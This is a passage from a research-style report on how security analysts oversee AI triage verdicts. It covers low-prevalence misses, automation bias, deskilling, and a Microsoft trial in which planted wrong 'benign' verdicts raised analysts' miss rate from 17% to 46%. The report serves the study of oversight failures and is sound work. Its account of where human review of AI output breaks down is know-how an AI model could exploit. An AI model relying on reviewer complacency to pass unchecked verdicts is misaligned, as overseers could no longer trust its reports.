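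The groups differed significantly in precision and time but not in recall, and Layman and Roden conclude that a lower share of false alarms would make analysts considerably more accurate. The precision result is weaker support for that than it appears. If the 86% group had judged attacks and harmless alarms exactly as the 50% group did, its precision would still have dropped to between about 0.31 and 0.39, depending on which of the reported averages one starts from, because it had 43 chances to raise a false alarm and only 7 to catch an attack. The observed median of 0.33 is in that range. Overall accuracy was practically the same in both groups, at 75% and 76%. The time difference is better evidence that a high share of false alarms hurts performance, since people spent about 21 seconds on an alarm when attacks were rare and about 16 when they were common.

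Prevalence can also affect how well people learn the job. Dutt, Ahn and colleagues (2012), in *Modeling the Effects of Base-rates on Cyber Threat Detection Performance*, trained 38 people on ten sets of 25 network events, with a new event every four seconds. Threats made up 12% of the events for one group and 52% for the other. A threat was any event that an outside user started and that set off an alert, but participants had to work out this rule themselves. After each set, they learned how many threats they had caught and missed, but not which ones.

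Both groups then took the same test, in which 32% of events were threats. Those who had trained on frequent threats caught 81% of the threats, while those who had trained on rare threats caught 37%. Their false positive rates, 8% and 4% respectively, did not differ significantly. The rare-threat group may have missed more because, according to participants' written explanations, its members often relied on the word "malicious" in an event's description, an unreliable clue, and tended to overlook the alerts.

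### Why the results disagree

| Experiment | Share of attacks | Attacks per person | Effect of rarity on recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sawyer and Hancock | 1%, 5% or 20% | 3, 15 or 60 | Lower at 1% |
| Sawyer and colleagues | 5% or 20% | 16 to 128 | 72% against 83% |
| Layman and Roden | 14% or 50% | 7 or 25 | No significant difference |
| Dutt and colleagues | 12% or 52% in training | 8 in the test | 37% against 81% |

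Layman and Roden suggest that recall suffers only when attacks are very rare, which would partly explain the result, since 14% is not rare for a SOC. Their experiment could also have missed a real effect. Mean recall was nine percentage points lower in the group with fewer attacks, but with seven attacks per person, a difference of that size is hard to tell from chance. Experiments on rare attacks all have this problem, because the rarer the attacks, the less data each participant provides on recall.

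Pace probably explains more. People who need longer to decide miss the attack on a timed display, but in a self-paced queue they can take that time, as the group with few attacks did. In a SOC, alerts don't disappear after three seconds, but a team that has to clear thousands a day can't take 40% longer on each one. An overloaded team may therefore perform more like the people using the timed display, where rarity did reduce recall.

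Few of these participants were working analysts. Students know less about attacks and lack the knowledge of a particular network that an analyst needs to recognise benign triggers. They also risk nothing by missing an attack. Layman and Roden argue that their volunteers resemble the novices who do much first-tier triage. That seems fair for general knowledge, but less so for habits formed over months when almost every alert was harmless. A one-hour experiment cannot reproduce those habits, which could make the low-prevalence effect larger in a SOC than in the laboratory.

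### Stricter criterion or poorer discriminability

A person who misses more attacks may have a stricter criterion or poorer discriminability (a lower d′). A stricter criterion lowers both recall and the false positive rate, whereas poorer discriminability typically lowers recall and raises the false positive rate. Researchers therefore need both rates to tell the two explanations apart. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) complain in *Beyond detection rate* that much vigilance research reports only recall.

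Reporting false positives does not help when there are hardly any, and in the experiment by Sawyer and colleagues they made up less than 1%. Suppose the false positive rate started at 0.5%, and recall fell from 80% to 69% only because participants adopted a stricter criterion. The false positive rate would then drop to about 0.2%. Even on the fast display, each person would go from less than one false alarm in ten minutes to about a quarter of one. That change is too small to detect, so the experiment cannot show whether the participants became more cautious or less able.

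Research on visual search mostly suggests that people miss rare targets because they adopt a stricter criterion for reporting one. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013) reports that breast radiologists missed cancers at 1% prevalence that they found when half the cases had cancer. Their false positive rate was also lower at 1% prevalence, though not significantly. People may also get into a rhythm of answering "nothing here" and respond before they have finished looking. That seems not to have happened in the impossible-travel experiment, where people slowed down when attacks were rare.

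A stricter criterion is often the right response when targets are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, and the students knew it, they missed 51% of the cancerous ones. An ideal reviewer with d′ = 2 who considered misses and false alarms equally bad would miss 54% at that prevalence. Such a miss rate is a mistake mainly because missing a cancer is much worse than raising a false alarm.

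People also carry over a criterion from earlier experience, which is harder to justify. The averages that Dutt and colleagues report allow a rough calculation. In the final test, people who had trained on frequent threats had a d′ of about 2.3 and a criterion of 1.4, compared with an ideal of 1.5 given the test's payments. Those who had trained on rare threats had a d′ of 1.4 and a criterion of 1.75, compared with an ideal of 1.2. With the ideal criterion, they would have caught about 57% of the threats instead of 37%. The criterion therefore accounts for about 20 points of the 44-point gap between the groups, and poorer discriminability accounts for the rest.

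The security evidence is divided. Training on rare threats affected both the criterion and discriminability, Sarno and Neider found lower discriminability, and Wei found no change in either. The best guess is that both change in a SOC. The criterion would shift because nearly all alerts are harmless, and discriminability would fall because analysts see too few real attacks to learn what they look like.

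The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If analysts have become too strict, a manager can explain how much harm a missed attack can do, or give them a higher share of attacks in some of their work. Epping and colleagues tested a version of the second remedy on a medical labeling platform. They kept the share of cancerous cells in the real work at 20% but raised it from 20% to 50% in practice items that came with correct answers. People then missed fewer cancerous cells in the real work. The drawback is more false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) recounts that, of seven manipulations Wolfe and colleagues tried, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved the detection of rare ones, and false alarms rose too. Planting test attacks among real alerts works on the same principle.

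None of that helps an analyst who can't recognise the attack. Raising discriminability takes better evidence about each alert or more examples of real attacks. Rest may also help if fatigue is the cause.

Adding a second reviewer reduces random errors but may not correct a criterion that both reviewers share. In the blood-cell experiment, Epping and colleagues combined the answers of seven people by majority vote. This reduced misses at most prevalences but increased them at 10%, because at that prevalence the typical person misjudged cancerous cells more often than not. Escalating an alert whenever any reviewer is suspicious would avoid this problem but produce more false alarms.

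The evidence conflicts most directly on training. Some of the research that Gawron reviews found that new operators' performance declined more sharply on watch if they had trained with many signals than if they had trained with fewer. The threat-detection experiment found the opposite. The results may differ because a radar trainee mainly has to learn how often to expect a signal, whereas the participants in the security task needed examples to learn what a threat was. An analyst has to learn both, which suggests training first on many attacks and then on a realistic queue. Nobody seems to have tested that order with analysts.

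Gawron also describes a "vicious circle" theory of vigilance, in which people estimate how common signals are from how often they report one. Each miss makes signals seem rarer, so the person requires stronger evidence before reporting one and misses more. SOC analysts would be especially vulnerable, since they often never find out that an alert they closed was an attack.

### The prevalence paradox

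Sawyer and Hancock call one consequence of automation the "prevalence paradox". As a filter stops more attacks, attacks become rarer among what gets through, and people become more likely to miss them.

A better filter can reduce the number of successful attacks even if employees miss a larger share of those that get through. Suppose a mail filter lets 500 attacks through in 10,000 messages, and employees miss 20% of them, so 100 succeed. A better filter lets through only 100. Even if employees now miss 40%, only 40 succeed. The total would rise only if the miss rate grew by a larger factor than the number of attacks fell. In the baggage experiment, prevalence fell fifty-fold and the miss rate rose fourfold, which would still eliminate more than 90% of the misses. People do become less valuable as a safety net, however. In the mail example, employees catch 400 attacks with the old filter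 and 60 with the new one.

A fall in prevalence does more harm when it comes from added harmless alerts, because the number of real attacks stays the same and analysts miss a larger share of them. Sawyer and colleagues describe a "prevalence denial attack", in which an attacker floods a network with traffic that sets off alerts but that people can easily recognise as harmless. A SOC can cause the same problem for its own analysts by turning on a noisy detection rule.

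Filtering can also raise the prevalence of attacks if it removes harmless alerts. In the earlier example, attacks were 1% of the queue but 15% of the alerts the AI labeled malicious, so an analyst reviewing those alerts should be less affected by the low-prevalence effect. The paradox applies to the alerts the AI labeled benign, where only 10 of 9,415 were attacks.

### AI errors as the rare target

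How often an analyst finds a wrong AI verdict depends on whether the AI called the alert malicious or benign. In the example, most malicious verdicts were wrong, so the analyst gets constant practice at overruling them. Benign verdicts were almost never wrong, and an analyst who reviews 60 of them per shift will see a missed attack about once every 16 shifts. If the AI's recall improves from 90% to 99%, that becomes about once every 157 shifts, or roughly once in eight months of work.

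There seems to be no security experiment in which people check AI verdicts that are wrong this rarely. Such an experiment would be expensive to run because, at the rate in the example, each participant would have to review more than 9,000 alerts to encounter ten missed attacks.

Radiology has comparable numbers for the AI but not for the people. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) pools results from retrospective studies of breast screening. The AI missed a cancer in 2 to 12 of every 10,000 examinations (0.02% to 0.12%), depending on the score threshold for flagging. These misses are about as rare as the missed attacks in the example.

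Studies of people reading scans alongside an AI tend to use samples with far more cancers than a clinic sees. For instance, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, used equal numbers of women with and without cancer. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) measures how often a second radiologist corrected the AI's false positives. Of the 420 spots the AI marked, 304 were not cancer, so its errors were as common as wrong "malicious" verdicts are in a SOC. The radiologist corrected 63% of the errors on large harmless calcium deposits, 46% on small ones and 21% on benign masses. If people leave common errors uncorrected this often, there is little reason to expect them to do better with rare ones. The figures do not measure how often a radiologist catches a cancer that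 the AI missed, which is the case most relevant to an attack labeled benign.

Studies of people supervising AI agents that write code or do office tasks come closer to the situation of an analyst reading an AI's report. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent whose output was correct, visibly broken or silently defective. Those who missed a silent defect were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the defect but misread it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), people reviewing a detailed record of an agent's steps missed small errors with large consequences.

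Defects were not rare in the coding experiment, so the low-prevalence effect can hardly explain why participants missed them. Plausible output was enough to cause the misses. In a SOC, wrong reports would also be rare, and the two problems probably reinforce each other, because an analyst who has read hundreds of correct reports has seen few examples of what a wrong one looks like.

One reason to expect a SOC to do worse than a screening clinic is that it gets less feedback about what it missed. A cancer that both the AI and the radiologist missed is usually found later, and Al-Bazzaz and colleagues could use two years of follow-up to determine which women had been healthy. A successful attack may never be discovered, so analysts can go on believing that the AI's benign verdicts are never wrong, with records that appear to confirm it.

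## How analysts come to accept AI verdicts without checking

Wrong AI verdicts are hard to catch when they are rare. But psychologists using flight simulators in the 1990s found that people also follow wrong advice when it is fairly common and they could check it at a glance. Most explanations of why analysts accept AI verdicts without checking them still come from that work.

### The flight-simulator experiment

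The best-known experiment is in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999). *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, gives fuller figures for what appears to be the same study. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and four gauges, and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint or a gauge entered its red zone.

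For half of the students, an automated aid announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told them that the aid could make mistakes, but that the gauges and the map were always right. Over 100 events, the aid was right 88 times, silent six times and wrong six times:

| What the aid did | Events | Average handled correctly with the aid | Average handled correctly without it |
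|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Gave no warning | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 (implied by the total) |
| **Total** | **100** | **88.7** | **83.7** |

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.2 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.9 of the six wrong instructions. Only one person followed none of them, and 23% followed all six.

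Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) argued that the gap should cause alarm about cockpit design. But the students with the aid did better overall, because they got 11 more events right when it was correct and about six fewer when it failed. According to the abstract of the 1999 article, people without the aid outperformed those with it, which is true for the 12 failures but not for the total.

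The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, putting it at about 82% when its instructions were correct 94% of the time. They still relied on it when the gauges contradicted it, so lowering their trust further might not have helped much.

Analysts know their field and have more at stake than students earning course credit, which should make them more likely to check the AI's verdicts. But checking is also harder for them. The students could check their aid by glancing at a gauge that was never wrong, while an analyst may need several lookups, any of which can mislead.

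### Why people skip the check

Reading the AI's verdict first can determine which evidence an analyst looks for. It is reasonable to start from the verdict, as the ideal analyst in the earlier example did when setting the starting probability. Anchoring means moving too little from that starting point. For example, an analyst told that the rt-guard.com alert was benign might have stopped looking after finding that the numeric address had a clean record.

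People can make commission errors because they never look at the contradicting evidence, because they see it and discount it, or because they look at it without taking it in. Software logs can reveal only the first of these, since an analyst who opens the right page and dismisses the evidence leaves the same log entries as a careful one. The flight experiment can't show how much anchoring contributed, because no participant judged the gauges before getting the aid's advice.

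Effort is a simpler explanation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the human preference for mental shortcuts as a strong predictor of automation bias. Every check takes effort, but it benefits the analyst only when the AI is wrong. Yet the students skipped checks that took almost no effort, so effort is probably not the full explanation. The aid did not free them to do other things better, either, since their tracking was no more accurate than the unaided students' and they found the session just as hard.

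Competing tasks may explain more. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that complacency occurs when a person's manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. In the classic demonstration, published by Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh in 1993, people in a flight simulation steered, managed fuel and supervised an automated system that was supposed to handle engine faults. They missed many of its failures, but caught nearly all when supervising it was their only task. On this account, people become complacent because they are attending to the work that nobody else is doing, not because they are lazy. In a SOC, that work could be an open incident or an update for a waiting manager.

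This creates a problem for tools that take over more work when analysts are busy. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) proposes such a tool, but warns that handling more events automatically at busy times can train the operator to approve its decisions without checking them. As safeguards, the paper proposes logging everything the tool hides from the operator and requiring review of a sample. It bases the warning on earlier research and does not measure the effect.

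A run of correct verdicts also reduces checking. In the 1993 experiment, people missed far more failures when the system's reliability stayed constant than when it alternated between high and low. Checking less seems reasonable as evidence of an AI's accuracy builds up, but an analyst's own experience provides very little of that evidence. In the queue described earlier, an analyst who reviews 60 benign verdicts per shift finds no missed attack in 94% of shifts. If the AI missed 50 of the 100 attacks instead of 10, the analyst would still find none in 73% of shifts, even with perfect checking.

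People may also check less because they feel less responsible for the decision. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots of highly automated aircraft fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. However, pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The researchers made that comparison after the fact, so it may show only that conscientious pilots both feel accountable and check. Some pilots also reported remembering cues that had never appeared, so professionals' accounts of what they checked may be unreliable.

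Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in teams as well as individuals, so adding a second person does not reliably prevent analysts from accepting AI verdicts unchecked. If an analyst approves a verdict because the AI has investigated it, and a colleague approves it because the analyst has approved it, both may have signed off without checking it.

### What SOC practitioners fear

The fullest account from inside SOCs is *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026). Between January 2025 and April 2026, the researchers interviewed 25 practitioners who had used large language models (LLMs), from 17 organisations. They were seven analysts, nine security engineers, three red teamers (who attack their own organisation to find weaknesses) and six managers or security chiefs. Each sketched an ideal LLM workflow, argued against it, and then rated five risks: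 hallucinations, bias, model drift (performance that degrades over time), data leakage and over-reliance.

Over-reliance received the highest rating in almost all the interviews, mainly because participants expected it to lead to missed attacks. Most attributed it to human factors rather than technical faults, and Thurner and colleagues sorted their explanations into seven:

| Factor | What participants described |
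|---|---|
| Lack of expertise | Analysts who know less about the subject trust automated suggestions more than senior colleagues do. |
| Familiarization | Constant use makes people less able to check independently. |
| Normalization | As trust grows, behaviour drifts towards uncritical acceptance. |
| Time pressure | Under a heavy workload, accepting the output is a shortcut. |
| Burnout and fatigue | Exhausted people have less capacity for critical evaluation. |
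| Presentation bias | An LLM can give a coherent explanation for a wrong answer. |
| Identification | People feel less accountable for a decision they share with an AI. |

One SOC manager described how skipping review could become normal. People find that an LLM works in daily life, so they start using it in security operations, where it also works. Then one day "they skip the review, because it's easier, right?" They skip it again, and eventually the LLM is making more and more of the decisions without anyone noticing. The manager was describing a risk rather than an incident at a particular SOC, but the account is plausible because a skipped review would rarely have caught anything.

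These are perceptions, and the interviews didn't measure how often anyone accepted a wrong verdict. A few participants admitted they don't always verify LLM output, but people may well overstate how carefully they check. The researchers, not the participants, put over-reliance on the list, with a definition that mentioned reduced human oversight, so its high rating doesn't mean practitioners would have named it first unprompted. Many did raise attacks on the LLM itself, which weren't on the list. The seven factors are best treated as hypotheses. Several match the laboratory findings, which is encouraging, but the match may partly reflect ideas practitioners had already heard.

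The interviews show that as practitioners delegate more to LLMs, they worry less about false positives and more about real attacks that a trusted model dismisses. One security chief said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." A majority therefore wanted LLMs to lean towards false positives and leave final verification to people.

That preference conflicts with the main review of the SOC literature. Tilbury and Flowerday (2024), in *Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers*, screened 599 articles and kept 48. They concluded that SOC automation should compete on low false positive rates, because its purpose is to reduce alerts, although they also considered missed attacks unacceptable. To limit complacency, they recommended that tools disclose their past reliability and confidence in each recommendation, justify their decisions, and show the options they rejected.

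The disagreement is partly about different tools. A detector that leans towards false positives adds alerts to the queue, whereas an AI that reviews existing alerts and leans the same way only calls more of them malicious. But checking those extra verdicts can also take a lot of time. Suppose the AI in the earlier example lowered its criterion until it caught 99 of the 100 attacks instead of 90. If its evidence follows the bell curves of signal detection theory, it would call about 2,800 of the 10,000 alerts malicious instead of 585. Analysts would have nearly five times as many malicious verdicts to review, and time pressure is one of the reasons practitioners give for not checking.

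Tilbury and Flowerday's companion review, *Humans and Automation: Augmenting Security Operation Centers* (2024), adds that analysts have reported missing, ignoring and failing to act on critical alerts. It recommends automating more of the well-defined processes and less severe threats, and keeping analysts in charge of ambiguous ones. Both reviews support keeping people involved, but they are weak evidence about how often complacency occurs, because most of the literature they cover is about building tools and the bias research they cite comes largely from aviation.

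Analysts may not want the job of checking an AI. *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers* (Tilbury and Flowerday, 2025) reports a survey of 720 analysts about two stages of incident response, in which they favoured either entirely human or fully automated handling over anything in between. Most of Thurner and colleagues' participants, however, preferred an AI that assists. The difference may come from the questions or from the participants, since only seven of Thurner and colleagues' 25 interviewees were analysts. If the survey is right, analysts like reviewing an AI's verdicts less than either alternative, and they may not put much effort into it.

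### Who is most prone

Practitioners usually say that junior analysts are the most likely to accept AI verdicts without checking. Some of those whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed argued that only experts can reliably spot an LLM's errors. Others considered LLMs most useful for junior staff, who by that argument can't reliably spot the errors. One engineer was pleased that juniors could ask a tool instead of a senior colleague, but the senior colleague then loses a chance to notice that a junior has misunderstood something.

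Junior analysts who rely more on AI aren't necessarily more biased. As the earlier calculations showed, less skilled analysts should overrule benign verdicts less often, so juniors may be right to defer more. To show that juniors are more biased, an experiment would have to compare how far juniors and seniors each depart from the reliance their skill justifies.

In other fields, expertise does not prevent automation bias. Wrong AI suggestions made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms, although the less experienced were more likely to follow them. More experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than less experienced ones. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in both novices and experts, and concluded that practice alone does not remove complacency.

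A senior security analyst can still know little about AI. One engineer who used LLMs every day told Thurner and colleagues that they didn't fully understand the models. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested whether knowledge of AI changes how much people rely on it, using a survey of 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They then saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer.

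Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background in AI from quiz answers, familiarity and experience. According to their model, people with the least background switched their answer after AI advice 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% for people with a moderate background and fell to 16% for those with the most. They interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge are the most overconfident.

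The evidence supports the rise better than it supports the size of the fall. Three-quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and nobody scored above 0.86. The published coefficients imply a switching rate of about 19% at 0.86, so the 16% figure seems to describe a score of 1, which nobody reached. People with the strongest background probably switch about as often as those with the weakest.

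Switching also isn't the same as over-reliance, since it includes changing a wrong answer on good advice. Among people who had done badly in practice rounds, the share of consequential switches that went from a wrong answer to a right one rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their AI background increased. This suggests that knowledge of AI helps people choose when to rely on it. But the participants were members of the public making snap judgements about aircraft, and they committed to an answer before seeing the advice, which analysts usually don't do.

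### Whether reliance erodes skill

If the AI does the lookups and writes the conclusion, analysts get less practice at both. *The Rationality of Automation Bias in Security Operation Centers* (2024), also by Tilbury and Flowerday, warns that automation can degrade cognitive skills in this way. One analyst interviewed by Thurner and colleagues feared that a SOC could become unable to function without LLMs, and asked, as a comparison, how many people can still read a conventional map. Neither source measures whether analysts lose skill.

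The loss of skill would matter most for the attacks the AI misses. In the earlier example, where a miss is a thousand times as bad as a false alarm, an ideal analyst with d′ = 2 would catch 8 or 9 of the ten attacks the AI called benign and escalate about 1,600 harmless alerts. If lack of practice reduced d′ to 1, the same analyst would catch at most 7 and escalate about 3,100 harmless alerts. A team facing about twice the work for a worse result might reasonably stop reviewing benign verdicts, which would reduce practice further.

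The most direct measurement comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) reports on four Polish centres that had introduced an AI for spotting growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28% of patients before its introduction and in 22% afterwards. The study had no comparison group, so a change in patients or workload could account for some of the drop.

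Junior analysts risk never acquiring the skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. Those who had used the assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. This is stronger evidence of cause than the colonoscopy study, but it covers a single short session. There seems to be no comparable measurement for security analysts, though a SOC could make one by having analysts work some alerts unaided before introducing the AI and again a few months later.

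## What analysts do when the AI verdict is wrong

Flight simulator studies and interviews give good reason to expect analysts to accept wrong AI verdicts, but they don't measure how often this happens in security work. The best measurement comes from a Microsoft trial, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), in which 167 professional analysts sorted emails that employees had reported, some with help from the company's Phishing Triage Agent. When the agent labeled an attack benign, analysts who saw its verdict missed the attack 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts who saw no verdict. When the agent labeled a harmless email malicious, seeing the verdict made little difference.

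### How Microsoft planted the errors

The emails came from a random sample of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. Expert graders judged 11 malicious and 82 harmless. The agent had labeled all 93 correctly, so Bono had to create errors to study.

To make the ten false negatives, Bono took malicious emails, changed the agent's verdicts to benign and swapped in rationales the agent had written for harmless emails of the same kind. For example, an attack impersonating Microsoft 365 got the rationale for a genuine Microsoft 365 email. Bono presumably made the five false positives by the reverse procedure, although the paper's description of them repeats the false-negative example. In both cases, Bono made sure that nothing in the borrowed rationale obviously conflicted with the email.

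Analysts probably find it easy to adopt the AI's reasons for calling an email benign. The paper's sample benign rationale lists consistent branding, an unsubscribe option and the absence of suspicious requests, most of which would fit any newsletter. Its sample malicious rationale describes a fake DocuSign notification with a link to an illegitimate domain, and an analyst can check the domain.

Each analyst reviewed 25 emails, five of them attacks. The agent's verdict was malicious for four of the attacks and one harmless email, and benign for 19 harmless emails and the remaining attack. Bono assigned the analysts at random to three groups:

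- The control group (52 people) saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- The aware group (56) saw the agent's verdict on the main screen and could open its rationale, a text file stored with the screenshots, links and attachments. The five emails labeled malicious came first. The instructions said that about 80% of malicious verdicts and 95% of benign verdicts were correct, which was exactly true of this queue.
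- The blind group (59) saw the emails in the same order as the aware group, but without verdicts, rationales or any mention of AI.

People earned four points for correctly judging an attack and one for correctly judging a harmless email. Microsoft ranked them by points and by speed, multiplied the two percentiles and paid them according to the result. The top tenth earned $85, the second tenth $70, the third $55, and everyone else who made a good-faith effort $35. Bono left out 13 people who scored below 40%.

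### Wrong benign verdicts did more damage

The control group never saw the verdicts, so its error rates show how hard each kind of email was without them:

| Email | AI verdict | Control group wrong | Aware group wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Malicious (correct) | 18% | 12% | Not significant |
| Harmless | Malicious (planted error) | 48% | 54% | Not significant |
| Harmless | Benign (correct) | 35% | 14% | p = 0.009 |
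| Attack | Benign (planted error) | 17% | 46% | p = 0.001 |

Each person saw one planted error of each kind, so the last row corresponds to 9 of 52 people in the control group and 26 of 56 in the aware group. Benign verdicts also helped, as the aware group wrongly flagged 14% of the harmless emails that the agent had labeled correctly, compared with 35% for the control group.

The paper's abstract claims that analysts "were not prone to rubber-stamping the agent's malicious verdicts", and the data support that, since almost half of the aware group rejected the planted false positive. The discussion section drops the word "malicious", which makes the claim too broad, because the paper itself describes analysts as less diligent about benign verdicts. Still, 30 of the 56 analysts caught the attack that the agent had labeled benign, so rubber-stamping was not universal there either.

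The contrast between the two kinds of error is less certain than it looks from the p-values. The trial had only one planted false positive per person, so the true effect of a wrong malicious verdict could plausibly be anything from 13 percentage points fewer errors to 24 points more. If both kinds of wrong verdict had the same effect, a gap as large as the observed one would turn up in roughly 7% of such trials, according to a rough calculation that treats each person's two errors as independent. The trial gives strong evidence that analysts who saw wrong benign verdicts missed more attacks, but only moderate evidence that wrong malicious verdicts do less harm.

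### How much of the shift was rational

An email that the agent labeled benign had a 5% chance of being an attack, compared with 20% across the whole queue. In points, a miss was four times as bad as a false alarm. Under the earlier rule for combining the verdict with their own evidence, analysts should overrule a benign verdict only on evidence at least 4.75 times as likely if the email is an attack as if it is harmless (the 19-to-1 odds that it is harmless, divided by four).

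What this does to the miss rate depends on the analyst's skill. On the emails that the agent labeled benign, the control group caught 83% of attacks and flagged 35% of harmless emails, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.3. An ideal analyst with that d′ gives a standard for comparison:

| | Attacks missed | Harmless emails flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Control group | 17% | 35% |
| Ideal analyst without a verdict | 25% | 25% |
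| Aware group | 46% | 14% |
| Ideal analyst who sees a benign verdict | 69% | 3% |

Seeing the verdict should therefore raise an ideal analyst's miss rate by about 44 points, but the observed difference was 29 points. By the trial's own standard, the aware analysts deferred too little to benign verdicts, even though they missed nearly half of the planted attacks.

Someone who copied every one of the agent's verdicts would have earned 35 of the 40 available points, more than the average in either the aware group (about 33) or the control group (about 29). Copying would also have been very fast, and pay depended on speed as much as on points, so the trial in effect rewarded accepting verdicts without checking them. Most analysts kept checking anyway, which is to their credit, though perhaps they never worked out the incentives.

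The aware group's d′ on these emails was about 1.2, nearly the same as the control group's, but its criterion moved from about 0.4 to 1.1. So it appears that the analysts could still recognise an attack almost as well, but needed more evidence before calling an email an attack.

The results fit less well with the explanation that the aware analysts skipped some of the checks. If they had approved a share of the benign verdicts unread and treated the rest exactly as the control group did, they would have had to skip 60% of the emails to bring false alarms down from 35% to 14%. They would then have caught only 33% of the planted attacks, but they caught 54%. One planted attack per person is little data for choosing between these explanations, and some analysts may well have skipped nearly everything.

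Whether a 46% miss rate is acceptable depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. The aware group behaved as though a miss were about 11 times as bad. If that ratio is close to the truth, the group's criterion was about right. If a miss is actually 100 times as bad, the group's reliance was badly miscalibrated, because an ideal analyst would miss only 3% of the planted attacks while flagging 72% of the harmless emails. The trial used one payment scheme, so it didn't test whether analysts would have become more careful with more at stake.

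Rejecting malicious verdicts was the hardest behaviour to justify. These verdicts were 80% correct, and a miss was penalised four times as heavily as a false alarm, so the ideal analyst would accept practically all of them, including the planted false positive. The aware group rejected 46% of the wrong malicious verdicts and 12% of the right ones. Rejecting the wrong ones gained the average person about half a point, while rejecting the right ones lost nearly two. By the trial's scoring this was under-reliance, although Bono presents the willingness to question malicious verdicts as reassuring.

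The trial can't show why the same people deferred so much more to the benign label than to the malicious one. Analysts may see investigating alarms as their job and an all-clear as permission to move on. They are also used to false alarms. The rationales may matter too, since rationales for a malicious label tend to cite a particular link, while those for a benign label mostly state that nothing was found.

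### Queue order, timing and realism

The comparison between the aware and control groups mixes the effect of the verdicts with the effect of the queue order. In the aware group's queue, the attack labeled benign always came after the five emails labeled malicious, in a run of 20 emails that contained no other attack. In the control group's queue, it could appear anywhere among the other attacks. People miss targets more often when they are rare (the low-prevalence effect), which could have raised the aware group's miss rate even without a verdict.

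Comparing the aware group with the blind group could have settled this, because the blind group saw the emails in the same order but without verdicts. Bono lists a comparison of the aware group with both other groups among the trial's main measurements, but the published table of errors covers only the aware and control groups. The paper uses the blind group only to divide up the productivity gain, attributing 83% of it to the agent's filtering of the queue and 17% to its verdicts and explanations. Order probably accounts for a minority of the 29 points, since 25 emails give people little time to form new expectations, but this is a guess that Microsoft could check with its data.

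The reported times also need correcting. The paper gives the aware group's average time per email as 2.8 seconds for malicious emails, 1.8 seconds for harmless ones and 50.5 seconds for all emails, but an overall average can't be higher than both of its parts. The figures fit if the first two are minutes per email and the third is the total minutes for the whole queue. Five malicious emails at 2.8 minutes each and 20 harmless ones at 1.8 come to 50 minutes. The same calculation for the control group gives 57.5 minutes, against a reported 56.9.

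Read this way, the aware group still spent nearly two minutes on an average harmless email, so it seems unlikely that most analysts were accepting verdicts without checking them. The group also spent about 53% longer than the control group on malicious emails, which Bono takes as a sign that analysts used the verdicts to direct their attention. But four of the aware group's five malicious emails were among the first five emails, when people were still learning the task, and first attempts usually take longest. The blind group's times would help here too, as would the time spent on the planted false negatives alone, which the paper doesn't report.

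Bono works at Microsoft, which makes the agent. The paper also cites the analysts' deference as a reason to auto-close emails the agent classifies as benign, which the product already does. A vendor has an obvious incentive to choose measures that make its product look good, but the jump from 17% to 46% is an awkward result for Microsoft to publish, which makes it more believable. The aware group had slightly fewer of the least experienced analysts, whose recall was 8 to 9 points higher than the others', but this explains only about one point of the gap.

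The planted errors were probably easier to catch than real ones. The control group missed 17% of the attacks chosen as false negatives and 18% of the other attacks, so the chosen ones were no harder than average. Attacks that an AI actually misses are likely to be harder for people too. Errors were also more common in the trial, where one benign verdict in 20 was wrong and the analysts knew the rate, than in the earlier example, where about one in 940 was wrong. An analyst who has gone weeks without finding a wrong benign verdict could easily do worse than the aware group.

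### Wrong advice given to people who aren't analysts

Most other experiments with deliberately wrong security advice use members of the public or students, so they are less informative about SOCs. But some show more about how people respond to bad advice.

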